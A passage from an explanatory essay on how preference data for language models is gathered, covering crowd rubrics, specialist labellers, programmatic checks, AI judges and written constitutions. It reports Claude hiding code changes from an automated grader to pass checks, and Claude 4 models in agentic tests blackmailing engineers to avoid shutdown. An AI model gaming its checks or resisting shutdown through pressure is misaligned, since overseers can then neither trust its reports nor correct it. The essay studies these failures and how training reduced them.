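Each criterion that a participant wrote was rated only by that participant. If the rating was the maximum of 10, the criterion has a weight of 10. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has the same weight, because 5 is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. Readers who think this gives one person with strong views too much or too little influence can see the formula and try another.

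Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four criteria per prompt, all highly rated and compatible with one another. This removes the conflicts by dropping the less popular side, and they acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

They tested both versions on new answers. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual people's comparisons. Against the crowd's combined ranking, the scores were right on about 75% of pairs. People's disagreements with one another can account for the difference. Suppose that the scores match the crowd's ranking with probability c, and that a share s of people side with the crowd on any given pair. Then

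agreement with one person = c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s)

If the agreement is 61% and c is 75%, s is 72%. This estimate is rough because the share will vary from pair to pair, but it suggests that a rubric that reproduced the crowd's ranking perfectly would still contradict individual participants on more than a quarter of comparisons.

Hitzig and colleagues present the scores mainly as a research tool. A policy trained to maximise them might learn to write long answers that touch on every criterion superficially.

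### Specialists and written reasons

Some developers have kept human comparisons but asked more of the labellers. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had labellers write down why they preferred one answer. They then used the RewardBench test to check whether these reasons improved a reward model.

| What the model learned to produce | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| A written comparison, then a verdict | 88.1 |
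| A verdict only | 90.0 |
| A score for each answer (Bradley-Terry) | 91.5 |
| The same, with strong preferences counting for more | 92.7 |

The labellers' reasons made the model slightly worse. With about 7,000 pairs, it may have spent much of its training learning to imitate their prose. Reasons can still help a developer audit labels, for example by showing that a labeller never checked a date, but Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests that they are weaker evidence of what drove the choice.

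Lambert wrote in 2026 that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. A contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. Developers use the early batches partly to calibrate the labellers, and expect to throw away more of the data from these batches than from later ones. NVIDIA has since released HelpSteer3-Preference, which covers a wider range of tasks and languages.

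Specialists' knowledge and practice should reduce slips and catch errors that a crowd would miss. They do less to resolve disagreements about what makes a good answer, such as the one between the three psychiatrists in the mental health study. A programme that assigned one of them to each case would produce labels that look expert but depend on which psychiatrist was assigned.

### Rewards that a program can check

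Developers can label some answers without a judge. In mathematics, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and mark the correct one as better. They can run code against tests. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can prompt a model once with the condition and once without it, then label the poem that meets the condition as better.

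The label reliably shows whether a poem meets the condition about the letter g, but not how good the poem is, so the check cannot rank two poems that both meet it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", and most disputes about tone, tact or harm are of that kind. More computing power or better tests would not let a checker settle them.

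A policy can also exploit a check that always gives consistent results. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in an October model report that in some training exercises Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. Claude had found a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted, as had the policies that found faults in reward models.

### What developers said in 2025 and 2026

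Developers still use human preference labels, but outsiders cannot tell how much they rely on them. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models "is unknown". He adds that, as of 2026, no open model had come with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

Cost has driven much of the change. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert explains that AI-generated data made experiments cheaper and faster, which opened the field to groups that could not afford human labels. He says the data only became reliable enough for this with models of about GPT-4's ability.

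Anthropic's statements from 2026 indicate that it uses preference judgments from both people and AI. In January, the company published a new constitution for Claude, a long document describing the values and behaviour it wants from the model. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. The system card for Claude Opus 5, released later that year, states that workers hired through data platforms help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it gives no numbers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, which could include choices by people, AI or both. An October report adds that training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback.

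*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gives the fullest account of why the mix changed. It examines the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's leading models of 2025. In fictional tests where they worked as agents, using software tools with little supervision, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had been ordinary RLHF on chats without tool use, which had been enough for a chatbot.

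The researchers tried to fix the behaviour by training on examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas. When they used a prompted language model to pick the examples, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Picking them with Anthropic's reward model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations, which were unlike the chats it had learned from. This is again a problem of coverage, and relabelling the old chats would not have solved it.

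A much smaller dataset worked better. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Misbehaviour fell to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The value judgements in this data come from the constitution and Claude's reading of it, not from a crowd, so a misreading could affect every example.

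### Consistent judges and shared errors

Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, gives a rule of thumb from the chapter on synthetic data: AI preference data is less noisy than human preference data but more biased.

Suppose each crowdworker labels 75% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, while an AI judge labels 90% correctly but always mislabels the same 10%.

| | Crowdworkers | AI judge |
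|---|---|---|
| One label is right | 75% | 90% |
| Two labels on the same pair agree | 62.5% | 100% |
| The majority of eleven labels is right | 97% | 90% |

For a developer buying one label per pair, the judge is the better choice. But it gets a tenth of the pairs wrong, and because it always gives the same answer, asking it again can neither reveal nor correct those errors. If those pairs have something in common, the error is systematic and a reward model will learn it.

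The rule of thumb overrates human labelers. Crowdworkers have rewarded evasive replies, copied sentences and American phone numbers, and a majority vote among eleven of them would have repeated those errors. Crowds and single models differ in degree, because a crowd at least contains people who might dissent, and their dissent can alert a developer to a problem. A developer who uses a single model gets no such warning, although running several different models can provide some.

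AI judges have also had biases that people mostly lack. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA cite tests from 2023 in which GPT-4 and Claude had a position bias of between 25% and 75%, meaning the order of the answers swayed their verdicts far more than it could have swayed NVIDIA's own labellers. Those models are old, and a developer can cancel position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A preference for a certain style or moral outlook is harder to cancel, because no simple swap reveals it.

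OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) is the best recent measurement of how well an AI judge agrees with a varied public. It used the same participants and many of the same prompts as the later rubric project. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the four answers to each prompt according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The average is therefore least informative on these topics, where developers most need to know how well the judge matches public opinion.

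The 80% agreement also may not be due to the written rules alone. OpenAI points out that the model had already trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. The rubric results support this suspicion. On the original answers, scores based on the participants' own criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on only about 60% of pairs. The two projects may have calculated agreement differently, but if the figures are comparable, GPT-5 Thinking predicted people's choices better from OpenAI's rules than a grader did from the criteria those people had written. Much of its success would then come from what it had learned from earlier preference data, including any biases in that data. Repeating the ranking with a model never trained on human preferences would show how much the text of the Spec contributes.

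### Principles that people can dispute

Defenders of written principles can argue that a crowd's labels are no more neutral than such principles and are harder to inspect. Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody can understand or summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, and that chatbot developers cannot avoid choosing principles, "even if they remain hidden or implicit". OpenAI likewise says that the Model Spec gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve".

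One prompt graded with a rubric comes from a parent who wants to talk to a child about their beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 Thinking outscored the chat version of GPT-5, partly because one criterion called for encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Anyone who thinks a chatbot should not promote this as a norm can delete the criterion and see whether the ranking changes. Ordinary preference labels don't allow this check because they record only which answer people liked more.

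People can read a principle without knowing how a model will apply it. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different models could apply that rule and rank the same responses differently. Outsiders need to see the decisions as well as the text to check a written standard. A developer could publish a sample of response pairs with the AI judge's choices, and people could then dispute particular decisions as they do court rulings.

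Developers have also experimented with letting the public help write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a process that gathers people's preferences through Polis, an online deliberation platform, turns them into a constitution and trains a model to follow it. People still disagree when they vote on principles. OpenAI reported that in an earlier grant programme, every session run by one team included a small group who felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions, and that majority voting produced rules this group strongly opposed. Some teams instead looked for proposals with strong support on both sides of a divide, which protects minorities better but may leave the most contested questions without a rule.

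Developers still make the final decisions. Anthropic calls its constitution "no doubt flawed" and says it sought comments from outside experts, but the company decides what goes in. After the 2025 survey, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It had inferred these changes from participants' rankings and comments, partly with a language model, and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.
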